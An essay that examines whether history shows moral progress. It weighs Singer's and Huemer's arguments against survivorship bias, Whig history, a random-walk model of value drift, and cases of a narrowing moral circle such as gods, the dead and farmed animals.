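# Survivorship Bias and Winners' History in the Case for Moral Progress

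## The claim that history shows moral progress, and how selection could produce it

Moral progress is change for the better in what people value or in how they treat one another. The belief that history as a whole shows such progress is old. Nineteenth-century historians described European history as a slow widening of sympathy and liberty, and in recent decades philosophers and social scientists have revived the idea, citing statistics on war, murder, slavery and the right to vote. Much of the modern debate concerns the moral circle, which is the set of beings whose interests a society treats as mattering for their own sake. The circle expands when a society begins to give a kind of being moral consideration, and contracts when it stops doing so. The familiar account of history includes many expansions and hardly any contractions.

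That story may be right, but it may also partly reflect who tells it and what evidence they happen to have. Before anyone relies on the trend, it is worth knowing how much of it would remain after correcting for both.

### Singer's expanding circle

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, gave the idea its best-known modern form. The image goes back to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, whom Singer quotes at the front of the book: benevolence first takes in the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally animals. Singer's early cases are moral codes that stopped at the border. Biblical law let the Hebrews buy permanent slaves from the surrounding nations but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. A Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC honours a man who killed seven enemies and, in the same breath, praises him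 for having brought sorrow to no one. Plato counts as an advance, because he urged Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks. (Everyone else remained fair game.)

On this account, reasoning moves the boundary. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who steps on for a short ride finds it hard to get off. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" fails as a justification, since everyone else can say the same, so each person learns to treat their own interests as one set among many. "It benefits my group" fails between groups for the same reason, and a person who rejects the first justification but accepts the second is inconsistent. Singer extends the argument to every creature that can feel pleasure or pain, but no further, because he thinks nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing.

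He does not claim that moral progress is steady, and one of his own examples includes a reversal. France stopped confiscating the estates of dead foreigners in 1790, but the Code Napoléon later limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated French citizens the same way. France did not lift that limit until 1819.

### Huemer's evidence

Singer argued mostly from the logic of justification and used history to illustrate it. The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, starts from history. He holds that values around the world have moved over the long run toward liberalism, by which he means recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. This is much broader than the word's meaning in party politics. He observes that nearly every ethicist today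 is a liberal by this definition, while highly illiberal views dominated most of human history.

Huemer's evidence falls under six headings, beginning with war and murder. He cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in what he calls primitive societies are killings by other people, mostly of men in war. He also reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval authorities, he recalls, executed people for stealing cabbages and tortured suspected witches until they named others, but over the past four centuries Europe and most of the world abolished torture. Slavery, which Aristotle thought a fair reason for going to war, is now illegal in every country, and Huemer plots the dates of abolition for 49 of them.

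Under racism and sexism, Huemer lists the spread of votes for women, which he dates from around 1920, and the end of American segregation laws in the 1960s. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, but about half were when he wrote. He counts a country as democratic if it scores 6 or more in Polity IV, a dataset that rates governments. The dataset leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, and its data are sparse before 1900. The last item on his list, decolonisation, relies most on a guess about motives. Huemer says that Genghis Khan would have had a Gandhi killed, and concludes that the British Empire ended because the British had a conscience.

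Huemer's list combines murder rates, which measure acts, with abolition dates, which record changes in law. For attitudes to war, he relies on quotations from Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Zola, who all found something to admire in it. A government can change a law well before or well after most people change their minds. Huemer acknowledges that many causes contributed to the fall in violence, but he maintains that a change in moral belief was one of them and is common to all six headings. He finds it "difficult to think of any issue" on which attitudes moved in the opposite direction.

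He also gives three reasons why this cannot be a random walk, the kind of drift that a series of coin tosses would produce. The changes fit together into one moral outlook, have kept the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society on Earth. He infers from this that liberalism is objectively correct. But all three reasons depend on how the sample was chosen. Whether the changes fit together depends on who chose the issues, and whether the direction held for centuries depends on which societies lasted and left records. The more societies arrived at these values separately, the more impressive the worldwide reach is.

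### Three claims that travel together

People who say that history shows moral progress usually mean that values changed in a steady direction and that the change was an improvement. Often they also mean that whatever caused the change would act on other minds too, so that intelligent beings with a quite different past (some writers include AI systems) would end up with roughly the same values.

The claims about direction, improvement and other minds each need separate evidence. The direction of change can be established by counting, at least in principle, so a slaveholder who thought abolition a catastrophe could still agree with Huemer about the dates. Showing that the change was an improvement requires a moral standard, which dates alone don't provide. The claim about other minds requires knowing what caused the change and whether that cause depends on anything peculiar to human beings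 or to the few societies in which it operated.

Singer asks whether the direction of moral thought since ancient times is "an accident of history" or the direction in which reason leads. He thinks reason leads there, so he expects rational, social beings "in some remote galaxy" to tend toward impartiality as well, though he adds that the constraints on this tendency could be much stronger or weaker there than here.

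One can accept the first two claims without being convinced of the last. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2023) argues that social change is biased toward moral improvement, but he does not assume that there are moral facts to discover. He attributes this bias to institutions, which store what one generation learns and pass it to the next, rather than to individual minds. If he is right, a clever reasoner who never belonged to such institutions might not tend toward moral improvement. Sauer also treats the expanding circle as just one type of moral progress, and often a by-product of others. This distinction matters when reading Huemer's figures, because a city can cut its murder rate by nine-tenths without anyone extending moral concern to a new kind of being. Evidence for one type of progress is therefore not automatically evidence for another.

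### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while ignoring those that did not. The stock example is the mathematician Abraham Wald's work on aircraft damage for a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* reproduces a colleague's recollection that the military was inclined to armour the parts of returning planes that showed the most hits. Wald pointed out that planes hit in the worst places had not returned and so were not in the data. Popular versions of the story add many details for which Casselman found very little evidence, but Wald's mathematical work is documented.

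In an invented example, Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, supposes that 400 bombers set out and 359 come back, with 202 hits among them. The fuselages have 78 of those hits and the engines only 39, so the fuselage looks like the part in need of armour. But the engines make up 27 per cent of the plane's surface and have 19 per cent of the hits. If enemy fire lands evenly over the surface, some engine hits are missing, and the planes that took them are missing too. From the pattern of returns Wald works out that a plane survives a single hit, averaged over all its parts, 85 per cent of the time. To get the figure for engines, he multiplies this average by the engines' observed share of hits over their expected share:

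$$0.85 \times \frac{0.193}{0.269} \approx 0.61$$

An engine hit therefore brings the plane down 39 per cent of the time. The same sum for the fuselage gives 5 per cent.

Wald's correction needed information that the returning planes could not provide. He knew how many planes had set out, and he had a reason to expect hits in certain proportions. Nobody has a complete list of past human societies or an agreed expectation of what they would have valued, so a historical correction will be much rougher than his and will have to use whatever outside evidence is available.

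### Winners' history

People in surviving societies also write the history of their own survival, which adds a second problem to survivorship bias. Winners' history is an account of the past shaped by the records, interests and standards of the societies that prevailed.

The classic criticism comes from the English historian Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1965), first published in 1931. The Whigs were a British political party, and in Whig history they and the Protestants repeatedly win liberty for everybody against the resistance of Tories and Catholics. Butterfield complains in his preface that such history amounts to "the ratification if not the glorification of the present" (quoted by the American Historical Association).

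Butterfield attributes the bias to how historians select their material, not simply to partisanship. Any general history has to leave out nearly everything. A historian who values, say, religious liberty looks back for people who resemble its modern supporters, sorts the rest into those who helped and those who hindered, and so acquires a convenient rule for what to omit. Butterfield calls this an "implicit principle of selection". The resulting story converges on the present because the historian chose its contents for their likeness to the present. The historian then mistakes the convergence for a discovery, and Butterfield calls the result "a gigantic optical illusion".

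Butterfield's main case is Martin Luther, whom Whig historians placed at the start of a line leading to modern freedom of religion. Butterfield replies that Luther shrank from his own principles of freedom when he saw some of their consequences, and that Protestants and Catholics alike wanted a single true church with everyone in it. In his view, toleration emerged very indirectly, because two intolerant parties had to go on living in one society. In Geneva and New England, where Calvinists had no rivals, the results gave little support to the theory that Calvinism breeds liberty. If he is right, at least one famous expansion owes less to moral reasoning than the escalator picture suggests, and a good deal to a stalemate that neither side wanted.

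Butterfield's criticism leaves room for a belief in progress. Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, argues that nearly everyone has read the book too negatively. On this reading, Butterfield rejected progress as a straight line that one party could claim for itself, but kept a notion of progress that emerges from opposing parties' dealings with each other. The text supports this to some extent. Butterfield does not object to historians who assume progress and know that they are assuming it. He objects when they then present the assumption as a conclusion, and this objection leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

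Winners' accounts also sometimes make their own age look bad to later readers. Singer mentions Assyrian kings who boasted in stone inscriptions of torturing their enemies and covering the valleys with corpses. The kings thought this reflected well on them, but modern readers take it as evidence of a brutal past. These readers may overestimate the brutality, since the kings may have exaggerated.

### Where selection can enter

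Five selection effects could bear on the claim of moral progress:

1. People who grade the past by present values will tend to find an approach to those values, whatever the values are.
2. Histories of progress list the groups that a society let in and pass over those it put out, so that what looks like growth may be partly a change of membership, as the essayist Gwern suggests in *The Narrowing Circle*.
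3. Peoples without writing, and the poor and defeated in societies that had it, left few records of what they valued.
4. Conquest, absorption and extinction removed many societies along with their values, so today's societies are the returning planes.
5. Countries that copied a value from a neighbour, or had a conqueror force it on them, look on a chart of dates like so many independent discoveries.

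Finding a selection effect does not by itself show that the trend is false. A selection effect can create the appearance of a trend where none exists. If values drift at random and each generation judges its ancestors by how closely they resemble it, each generation will see progress. A selection effect can also exaggerate a real trend, as would happen if archaeologists published burial sites full of broken skulls more readily than peaceful ones. It can also hide real improvement. When a massacre goes unrecorded because no descendants of the victims survived and no king boasted of it, the past looks less violent than it was, and the improvement since then looks smaller.

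Selection can also cause a real trend. Suppose that societies with liberal values grew faster than others, or beat them in war, while no society changed its values. The world's average values would still have become more liberal, and an accurate chart would show it. The claim about direction would then be true, but this history would give much less support to Singer's expectation about the remote galaxy, because nobody had to be persuaded of anything.

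## Choosing a standard that does not guarantee the answer

Anyone who asks whether values have improved needs a standard. Most people use their own values, which they absorbed mostly from their society, and that choice largely determines the answer. The society of fifty years ago will usually resemble today's more closely than the society of a thousand years ago does, whichever way values moved in between. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, calls it "trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values".

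Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither Moral Progress?*, mocks the inference with an imaginary chart. Someone plots how much each past society differed from the present, sees that the difference has been shrinking for centuries, and extends the line. They must then predict a future "even less different from the present than the present".

Yudkowsky considers the reply that people don't think themselves morally perfect. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for instance, and can easily imagine a later civilisation condemning his own for how it treated them. But a person can imagine better values than their own and still be wrong about how values changed in the past. So he asks believers in moral progress for evidence that the changes had a direction, unlike a random walk, and to explain how people acquired an ideal they had previously lacked.

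### The Random Walk and the Arc of History

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) restates the first of those demands in a form that researchers could in principle check. He imagines that a culture's values vary along 26 parameters, A to Z, each on a scale from −1 to +1. One society might value racial egalitarianism highly, at +0.8, while another puts it at −0.3 because its members believe they ought to favour their own race. Sexual purity might be at +0.4 in a society that worries about impure practices and at 0 in one that treats them as a matter of taste.

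On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these values shift at random and there is no real progress. People simply approve of the values they have ended up with. On the Arc of History Theory, there is a best set of values, say A at +0.8, B at −0.2 and C at 0, and cultures tend to approach it slowly, with setbacks. A culture that starts at −0.6 on parameter A might move to −0.4, then to −0.1, slip back to −0.2, and then reach +0.2.

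Both theories predict that people today will look back and see improvement. This is obvious for the Arc of History, but showing it for the random walk takes a short calculation.

### How much apparent progress a random walk produces

Suppose that values vary along *d* parameters, and that in each century every parameter moves by a random step that averages zero and has variance *s*², so that *s* is the size of a typical step. The steps are independent of one another. Over *k* centuries a parameter moves by the sum of *k* steps. Squaring that sum gives *k* squared steps, each worth *s*² on average, plus products of different steps, which average zero because the steps are unrelated and have no preferred direction. The expected squared change in one parameter is therefore *s*²*k*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two sets of values is the sum of the squared differences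 on all the parameters. For a society *k* centuries ago, the expected squared distance from today's values is

$$E[D_k^2] = d \cdot s^2 \cdot k$$

With 26 parameters and a typical step of 0.1, a twentieth of each scale's length, the squared distance grows by 26 × 0.01 = 0.26 per century. After twenty centuries it is 5.2, so the typical distance is the square root of 5.2, or about 2.3.

| Society | Distance from today's values | Distance from the values of twenty centuries ago |
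|---|---|---|
| Twenty centuries ago | 2.3 | 0 |
| Ten centuries ago | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One century ago | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Today | 0 | 2.3 |

An observer today who grades each society by its closeness to present values finds twenty centuries of improvement, while an observer from the first society who grades by that society's values finds an equally steady decline. They could agree on every historical fact, and the walk gives no reason to prefer either observer's judgment.

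The distances also make progress seem to have sped up recently. The gap to the present closes by only 0.7 between twenty and ten centuries ago, but by 0.5 in the last century alone. Sauer notes that most of the moral gains he discusses are extremely recent, and suggests that progress comes in bursts that start slowly and then accelerate. He may be right, but a driftless walk viewed from its endpoint would show much the same pattern.

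These figures are averages, and how far a single history can depart from them depends on the number of parameters. *The Illusion of Ethical Progress*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a walk along one line often doubles back on itself, whereas a walk in many dimensions hardly ever returns to where it was and so appears to be going somewhere. If the steps follow a bell curve, the society of twenty centuries ago is closer to today's values than the society of ten centuries ago about 35 per cent of the time with one parameter, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 26. Individual centuries still move away from today's values fairly often (about 28 per cent of the time for the earliest century in the table), so one should expect a random walk, too, to produce a record of broad improvement with setbacks.

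The calculation treats the parameters as independent and ignores the ends of their scales. If attitudes to slavery, torture and voting tend to move together, the 26 parameters behave like a smaller number, and the illusion becomes less reliable. Huemer replies that the changes fit together too well to be random, which is an argument about their causes. A parameter at +0.9 also has little room to rise, so the formula overstates how far values can drift. If parameters turn back when they reach an end, the typical distance levels off at about 4.2, which is how far apart two randomly picked sets of values typically are. The formula would reach that figure after about 67 centuries, and societies further back than that would all seem about equally bad.

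### Most people say that morality is declining

Surveys usually find that a majority of people think morality has declined, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if people always judged by present standards and found the present best. In *The illusion of moral decline*, the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters asked about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. A majority said it had got worse on 84 per cent of the questions, and the share reporting decline was no different at the end of the period than at the start. They also found 58 such questions covering 59 other countries, and a majority reported decline on 86 per cent of them.

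Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for evidence that conduct had worsened. Pollsters had also asked people about the present, for example whether they had been treated with respect the day before or had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Across 107 such questions, which about 4.5 million Americans answered between 1965 and 2020, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Ratings of contemporaries had stayed flat while respondents kept reporting a decline. They suggest that people notice bad behaviour in the present more than good, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones.

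This is a problem for the view that people cannot help admiring their own age. It also gives Huemer some support, since a public so ready to see decline is unlikely to have invented a story of progress. But the questions mostly concern everyday kindness and honesty, not issues like slavery or the vote. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded topics from the American questions on moral change if their moral relevance had shifted over time, as with men holding doors open for women, or if Americans differed on them, as with churchgoing. So they left out much of what a study of changing values would need to examine.

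On the few questions that did touch on the moral circle, many respondents saw improvement rather than decline. Some 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of gay people and of people with physical disabilities. The perceived decline is also too recent to offset the present-standards effect over centuries. In one of the later studies, respondents placed the start of the decline at about the time they were born. The study asked 387 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different dates. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the respondent's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth and 4.27 for 2021.

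The philosopher Tim Sommers adds in *Why Is the World in Moral Decline?* (2023) that the verdict depends on what counts as morality. Someone who believes that same-sex marriage is wrong may find their neighbours pleasant and still think society morally bankrupt. A survey of everyday niceness would leave out what that person considers most important.

### Fixing a standard before looking

An obvious remedy is to choose a standard, and a rule for scoring each society by it, before examining the record. The past can then come out ahead. Total utilitarianism, for example, holds that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. According to Forethought, the shrinking of families over the past two hundred years has arguably been an enormous loss by that standard. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion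 people, most of them presumably glad to be alive, but few histories of moral progress mention this loss.

Anyone who writes down a standard today already knows roughly how history went. According to the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, several philosophers, including Huemer, treat some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, as so obviously progressive that they need no further argument. They rely on the fact that hardly anyone now defends slavery. LSE's *Moral progress* similarly describes a literature that proves past progress by citing changes "that we now take as common sense moral improvements". The agreement may well be correct, but a random walk in moral views that ended somewhere else would also have produced agreement, about other things.

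One could draw the standard from a wider range of cultures. The Blog of the APA cites research that finds values such as care for family, reciprocity, fair division and respect for property in a great many cultures. These values are a better starting point than the views of a few Western philosophers, but the researchers mostly studied cultures that exist today, and cultures disagree on many important questions. In a 2020 survey, 94 per cent of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7 per cent of Nigerians.

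Even an agreed standard can turn out to be the wrong one. If moral progress means that people help one another more, Yudkowsky observes, then the most advanced world is one in which everybody helps everybody else all the time. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared such a life to ants following one another in a circle. Readers who find that unappealing must be using another standard that they have not stated. Defining progress as the spread of democracy cannot explain how the first person to think democracy a good thing came to think so. *Beware Moral Fashion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes that people agree on a precise, canonical way of evaluating whole packages of morals and norms, and concedes that this is "a huge ask". Without such agreement, a careful investigator can write down several rival standards in advance and publish the result for each,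 including any embarrassing ones.

### Measuring welfare

The philosopher Jeremy Evans (2017), in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress*, thinks that rival schools can agree on an indicator of moral progress without agreeing on what moral progress is. He draws an analogy with pain. Philosophers dispute whether pain is just a brain state, but those who deny it still trust anaesthetics, because everyone accepts that pain and brain states go together. Evans proposes population welfare as the indicator, meaning how well people's lives are going on average. He favours measuring it by combining people's reports of how satisfied they are with records of things such as health and schooling. He cites studies in which happier people are more generous and cooperative, and happier countries have more social equality, fewer human rights violations and less intolerance of immigrants.

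Evans admits that the indicator can mislead. Average welfare would rise if a disease wiped out the frail, or if somebody killed all the unhappy people. In the United States, racial and sexual equality improved over several decades while happiness, by some measures, barely changed. He thinks such problems diminish when one compares many populations.

Sauer's evidence for the correlation between welfare and moral progress raises a more awkward problem for historical use. Tolerance of immigrants and support for democracy are themselves modern liberal values, so if they are part of that evidence, the argument relies on present standards again. Psychologists have measured happiness only since the 1950s, so for earlier periods Sauer looks to poetry, song and religious ritual. He finds a good deal of misery there, though he concedes that only the richest people could leave such testimony. Facts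 about lifespans and the deaths of children are more reliable evidence, and people in the past did not need liberal values to want their children to live.

Yet child deaths, like murders, can fall without anyone changing their moral beliefs. The Blog of the APA calls such improvements "wide" moral progress, as opposed to "narrow" moral progress, in which attitudes change. Claims about the moral circle are about narrow progress, so welfare figures support them only if other evidence links the improvement to a change in whom people cared about.

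### Standards that people in the past accepted

An investigator can avoid relying on present values by using an earlier society's values to judge what came later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines people who have always believed that beings with minds and social lives like their own deserve to be treated as equals, and who then discover that a group they had excluded has such minds. Their principle stays the same and their knowledge improves, so the direction of the change does not depend on who is looking back.

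An investigator who judges the present by past standards can still bring in present values by choosing only the standards that modern societies meet. People in the past also prized piety, obedience, martial honour and chastity, and modern societies do poorly by several of those standards. A fairer test would use everything an earlier society cared about, weighted roughly as that society weighted it.

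Sauer offers a broader defence against the charge of circularity. First, he notes that the charge applies to every field. People judge modern science better than older science by today's scientific standards, and they could hardly use any others. Second, he denies that the choice between past and present standards is arbitrary. If a society of chess players woke one morning as poker players for no reason, they would be silly to look down on chess. But if chess had suited only some players, the dissatisfied had demanded rules more like poker's, and the new rules had worked for more people, the poker players would have learned something from experience. Sauer thinks moral change has been like this second case. He also compares it to the rise of modern biology, which grew up within a religious outlook and replaced it when that outlook failed by its own standards.

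The point about learning is a good one, but values can grow out of earlier ones without anyone having learned anything. Each step of a random walk also starts where the last one ended. Sauer must also show, case by case, that people changed their values because the old ones had failed in ways they could recognise at the time. In his parable, poker also worked for more people, but that is a welfare standard of the kind that needed defending. The comparison with science is weaker still, because a sixteenth-century navigator with no faith in modern astronomy could see that a ship using it reached port. It is harder to say what comparable evidence there would be for someone who sincerely believed in slavery.

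Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers the charge differently, by defining progress as the particular changes that a person would endorse, for instance because they came from better knowledge and reasoning, whatever else happened over the same period. He gives the growing acceptance of homosexuality as an example and expects most readers to agree. Under this definition, "progress" no longer means merely "later". But changes that someone endorses are no evidence about history's overall direction unless that person searched just as hard for changes they would deplore.

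### Testing for direction

Schwitzgebel avoids choosing a standard by looking for patterns that the two theories predict differently. If the Arc of History Theory is true, some values should be magnetic, meaning that societies that hold them rarely abandon them and those that stray come back. Societies that start far from those values should also tend to move toward them. If the Random Walk Theory is true, no value should be especially hard to abandon, and trends should be temporary and run in both directions. He suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to see, for example, whether societies that come to value democratic representation tend to go on valuing it. He admits this would be difficult to do well.

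A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had earlier proposed a simpler version, counting how often societies reverse particular moral judgements. A random walk should produce more reversals than a process with a direction. The count should begin as early as possible, because a recent change may not have had time to reverse.

Tests of this sort can go wrong within a single culture if its values have momentum. Suppose each century has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the previous century's direction. The first direction is a coin toss, so the process favours neither side. Yet values would move the same way for ten centuries in a row about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 1 time in 512 for an ordinary random walk. A historian of that culture would find a long trend with few reversals, and might reasonably conclude that something was pulling its values toward a goal. A reader raised this objection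 with Schwitzgebel, who answered that comparing cultures is the better test. With momentum but no favoured direction, about half of all cultures should drift one way and half the other. Eight cultures would all drift the same way less than 1 per cent of the time, if none influenced the others.

Magnetism is harder to interpret, because values can persist when powerful people benefit from them or when dissent is dangerous. The Blog of the APA quotes a historian's description of slavery as "the perennial institution", which lasted for millennia. An investigator who ran the test in 1700 would have found that societies that accepted slavery were very unlikely to stop. The scales can also create a false magnet near the middle, since a society at +1 or −1 can only move inwards.

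A set of values that passed both tests would have a direction, but that direction might have nothing to do with morality. Schwitzgebel added a note making this point after the philosopher François Kammerer pointed out that Schwitzgebel's two theories do not cover every possibility. Under a theory Schwitzgebel calls Capitalist Dominance, history has an arc, but not a moral one.

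## Counting those excluded as well as those included

Testing whether moral change has a direction requires a record of changes both ways. Huemer could hardly think of an issue on which attitudes had moved away from liberalism, but he would not have found one by searching in the usual way. A historian who starts with the beings that matter today and asks when each began to matter will find only expansions. To find contractions, the historian must also start with whatever people in an earlier society thought it wrong to harm or neglect, and trace what happened to each.

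Looking for losses is also less comfortable. Forethought notes that pointing out where morality has got worse is often taboo, because it can mean defending a view that most people now reject.

Each entry on the list should give a place, dates, and what changed: people's belief that the being exists, their concern for it, the law, or how they treat it in practice. These often change separately, and most arguments about contraction depend on which of them should count.

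### Gwern's narrowing circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen looks for cases where moral concern has narrowed. The essay responds to vegetarians who argue that moral concern always widens, that animals are next, and that people may as well give up meat before later generations condemn them for eating it. Gwern thinks this argument assumes its conclusion. People call it progress when a being joins the moral circle, but when one leaves, they say it never existed or never mattered, so nobody records a loss.

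The gods are Gwern's largest case. In Herodotus, the god Pan meets a messenger on the road and complains that the messenger's city has neglected his sacrifices. The legislature listens respectfully and corrects the neglect. Greek cities consulted oracles on affairs of state and filled Delphi with gifts. Gods owned property, had wishes and took offence, and people gave those interests enormous weight. Westerners have since stopped giving moral concern to almost all of these gods, along with their sacred places and animals. Gwern wonders whether snakes, once among the most common sacred animals, are better off as ordinary animals in an expanded moral circle.

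The dead have also lost a good deal, and Gwern suggests that there has "never been a worse time to be dead". William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, chiefly so that people would pray for his soul for ever. He provided ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them and nobody else if its income failed. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who found that only one chaplain remained and that Wykeham received two prayers a year. English common law forbids wills and trusts that run indefinitely. People dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and ground some of them into brown paint.

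Other beings have moved in and out of the circle of moral concern. Rome's earliest law code ordered fathers to kill deformed sons at once. Later emperors forbade infanticide, although a Christian writer of the time complained that everyone ignored the ban. Early Christians also banned infanticide but seem to have permitted abortion, which most churches later condemned. Gwern sees no consistent trend in this. He is unsure even whether concern for future generations has grown. Falling birth rates and rising debts might show that it has declined, but he thinks the evidence is poor either way. He ends by asking whether the circle is expanding or merely shifting.

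### Losses that correct a mistake

One reply is that a person who stops sacrificing to Pan because Pan does not exist has not become less caring. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis making this point about witches. Lewis thought people would still want their neighbours executed if they believed those neighbours had sold themselves to the devil for the power to kill, so giving up witch trials was an advance in knowledge, not in morals.

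Lewis is probably right, but his point applies to gains as well as losses. Huemer's evidence of past cruelty includes the torture of suspected witches, and by Lewis's reasoning some of the improvement since then is factual rather than moral, though a believer in witches could still have objected to the torture. The same goes for any group that people began to respect after learning that its members thought and suffered much as they did. A list that removes losses with a factual cause but keeps such gains is biased towards showing that moral concern widened, whatever actually happened.

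A workable test is whether someone who still held the old belief would accept the new treatment. A sincere worshipper of Pan would not, so Pan comes off the list. Most of Wykeham's missing prayers probably come off too, because few people at Oxford still believe in purgatory. The ban on perpetual trusts stays on, because the courts overrule the dead person's wish even though everyone agrees that the person existed and wanted the money spent in a certain way. Foetuses also stay on, because people who agree about the biology still disagree about abortion.

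Religious believers are a harder case. Gwern points out that atheists are a small minority in nearly every country, yet the wishes of gods and spirits rarely stop a profitable building project. If believers still think these beings are real, their moral concern has narrowed. But Gwern also suspects that most believers don't really believe, because they don't act as if they did. In that case their beliefs have changed, and his best example is weaker evidence that moral concern has narrowed.

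Singer's standard includes only beings that can feel, so it would remove gods, graves and sacred places from the list more directly. It would also make farmed animals the most important entry.

### Farmed animals and prisoners

Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms and killing some 200 million chickens every day. Forethought lists this among several regressions a utilitarian might see in the modern world. The others include mass imprisonment, consumerism, excessive caution about nuclear power and new drugs, and the recent retreat from globalisation. Forethought grants that all of them are disputable. Factory farming and mass imprisonment bear on the moral circle, though most of the others have little to do with it.

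A defender of the expanding circle can answer that the treatment of farm animals got worse while attitudes stayed the same. People who paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear would probably not have objected to factory farming on principle, but they lacked the technology for it. On this view, farm animals were always outside the circle or close to its edge, and factory farming did not push them further out.

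This is plausible for chickens, but it also weakens the defender's evidence. If a change in treatment counts only when it comes from a change of heart, then some apparent expansions have to be excluded along with the contractions. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, although plenty of people have spied on it. Gwern doubts that Americans have come to value the lives of traitors, and thinks the country is too secure for treason to threaten it. In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, one speaker expects everyone to discover a sudden respect for animal rights once somebody invents vat-grown burgers. Historians would no doubt describe that change as another widening of the circle.

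The rise of imprisonment is harder to explain without a change in attitudes, because legislators chose longer sentences, including life terms for a third offence. American state and federal prisons held about 200,000 people in the early 1970s, about 1.6 million at their peak in 2009 and about 1.25 million at the end of 2023, so this regression has partly reversed. Conditions matter too. A writer whom Gwern quotes estimated around 2012 that at least 50,000 men were in solitary confinement on any given day. Early American Quakers had planned prisons based on solitary confinement but gave up the idea because it drove inmates mad, so one can condemn the practice by an old standard as well as a modern one.

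### Contractions that may be improvements

Sauer thinks that most contractions make sense. One of his examples is a former village church in Germany, now a holiday let, where he once spent a weekend with a party of twenty. He finds it hard to imagine that the building ever gave people so much fun as a church. His other examples include hereditary nobles, whose privileges Germany abolished in 1919, and the pigs and donkeys that courts used to try for crimes. The philosopher Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, agrees that expansions can be mistakes, because people can extend concern to things that have no welfare. New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, and Sauer sees the value of the gesture to the local Māori but suspects that a less animistic solution was available.

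The list records the direction of change, so all these contractions belong on it even if they were improvements. The peasants who worshipped in Sauer's church would probably not have called its new use an improvement. A defender who counts contractions as progress can also no longer simply infer improvement from widening, because some of the improvement now consists of narrowing.

Sauer goes further and says that people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason. The obvious counterexample is the dehumanising of minorities. He answers that persecutors see their victims as vicious or disgusting enemies, not as things that don't matter either way. Ruiz describes such cases better. He thinks people have given some beings, such as enemy soldiers and swarming insects, negative weight, meaning they thought it good to destroy them. A minority whose weight falls below zero has lost more than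 one whose weight falls to zero, so persecution should rank among the worst contractions.

### One list under three rules

Suppose an investigator lists twelve kinds of being whose standing changed in the West between antiquity and today. Six gained standing (foreigners, enslaved people, women, religious minorities, gay people and newborn infants) and six lost it (gods and spirits, the dead, sacred places, sacred animals, foetuses and farmed animals). The investigator leaves prisoners off the list as too hard to classify, because they escaped judicial torture but got long sentences and solitary confinement.

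| Rule | Gains | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each kind of being | 6 | 6 | No change |
| One point for each kind that can feel | 6 | 2 or 3 | Wider |
| One point for each individual affected today | At most 8 billion people | Over 70 billion farmed animals a year | Narrower |

Counting by kinds gives six gains and six losses, but the result depends on how the investigator divides things up. Combining gods, sacred places and sacred animals into one entry for religion gives six gains and four losses. If only beings that can feel count, gods, places and the dead drop out, leaving sacred animals, farmed animals and, if one thinks they can feel, foetuses. Accepting the other replies as well would remove farmed animals, because attitudes to them did not change, and perhaps sacred animals, because people stopped believing in their gods. Hardly any losses would remain, but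 the investigator would then have to apply the same tests to all six gains.

If every individual counts equally, farmed animals outweigh everything else. The gains cover at most the world's population of about 8 billion, because a person who belongs to several of the groups that gained is counted only once. The losses, at about 70 billion, are nearly nine times as large. The two sides balance if each animal counts for about a ninth of a person (8 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.11).

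However, most of these animals are chickens, and a chicken bred for meat lives for about six weeks. If all 70 billion lived that long, the number alive at any one time would be

$$70 \text{ billion} \times \frac{6}{52} \approx 8 \text{ billion}$$

This figure is roughly equal to the number of people. Measured by time lived, those excluded and those included are therefore about equal if a chicken counts as much as a person, and the moral circle has widened if a chicken counts for less.

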